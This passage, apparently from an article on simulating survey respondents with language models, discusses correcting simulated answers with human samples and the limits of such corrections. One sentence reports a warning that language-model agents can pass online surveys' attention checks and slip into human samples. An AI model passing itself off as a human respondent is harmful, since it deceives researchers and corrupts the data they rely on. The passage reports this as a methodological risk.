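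Earlier estimates of how many human respondents a simulation is worth were higher. Claude Fable 5.2, given the national result, predicted a group's opinion about as well as a sample of 163 of its members. That figure is an average over groups whose real answers were known. Applying it to a new group assumes that the model is as accurate there, which is again heuristic validation. The paired correction loses most of that gain, but its estimate stays valid if the model is wrong about the group.

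The correction also carries over any bias in the human sample. If the paired people are unusually keen on public transport, the corrected estimate will describe people like them. Wang and colleagues warn that language model agents can now pass the attention checks that online surveys use to exclude careless or fake respondents. If enough agents get into the human sample, the researcher will be correcting simulated answers with other simulated answers.

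### Where there are no human answers

The method subtracts real answers from simulated ones, so it needs real answers to the question. This rules it out for passengers on an unbuilt railway, next year's opinions and groups that nobody can reach, which are some of the cases where simulation is most attractive.

A planner could borrow a correction, for example by measuring how much agents overstated the effect of past fare rises and scaling down their prediction for a new one by the same factor. This assumes the error will be the same next time. If the agents overstated five past fare rises by between 50% and 70%, the assumption is reasonable for a sixth of similar size. If the errors ranged from an understatement to a fourfold exaggeration, the borrowed correction is little better than a guess. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes a similar argument about experiments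 that show users different versions of a product. The conditions for replacing users cannot be checked for a new version, and they become less plausible the more it differs from earlier ones.

Simulations can still help researchers decide which studies to run with people, a use that Hullman and colleagues consider less risky, but the screening is rough. In one set of simulated experiments, the model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and missed two of the smaller ones. In Cui and colleagues' replication of psychology experiments, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A researcher who tests 20 ideas on agents may therefore find that most seem to work, and will still need human participants to find out which ones do.
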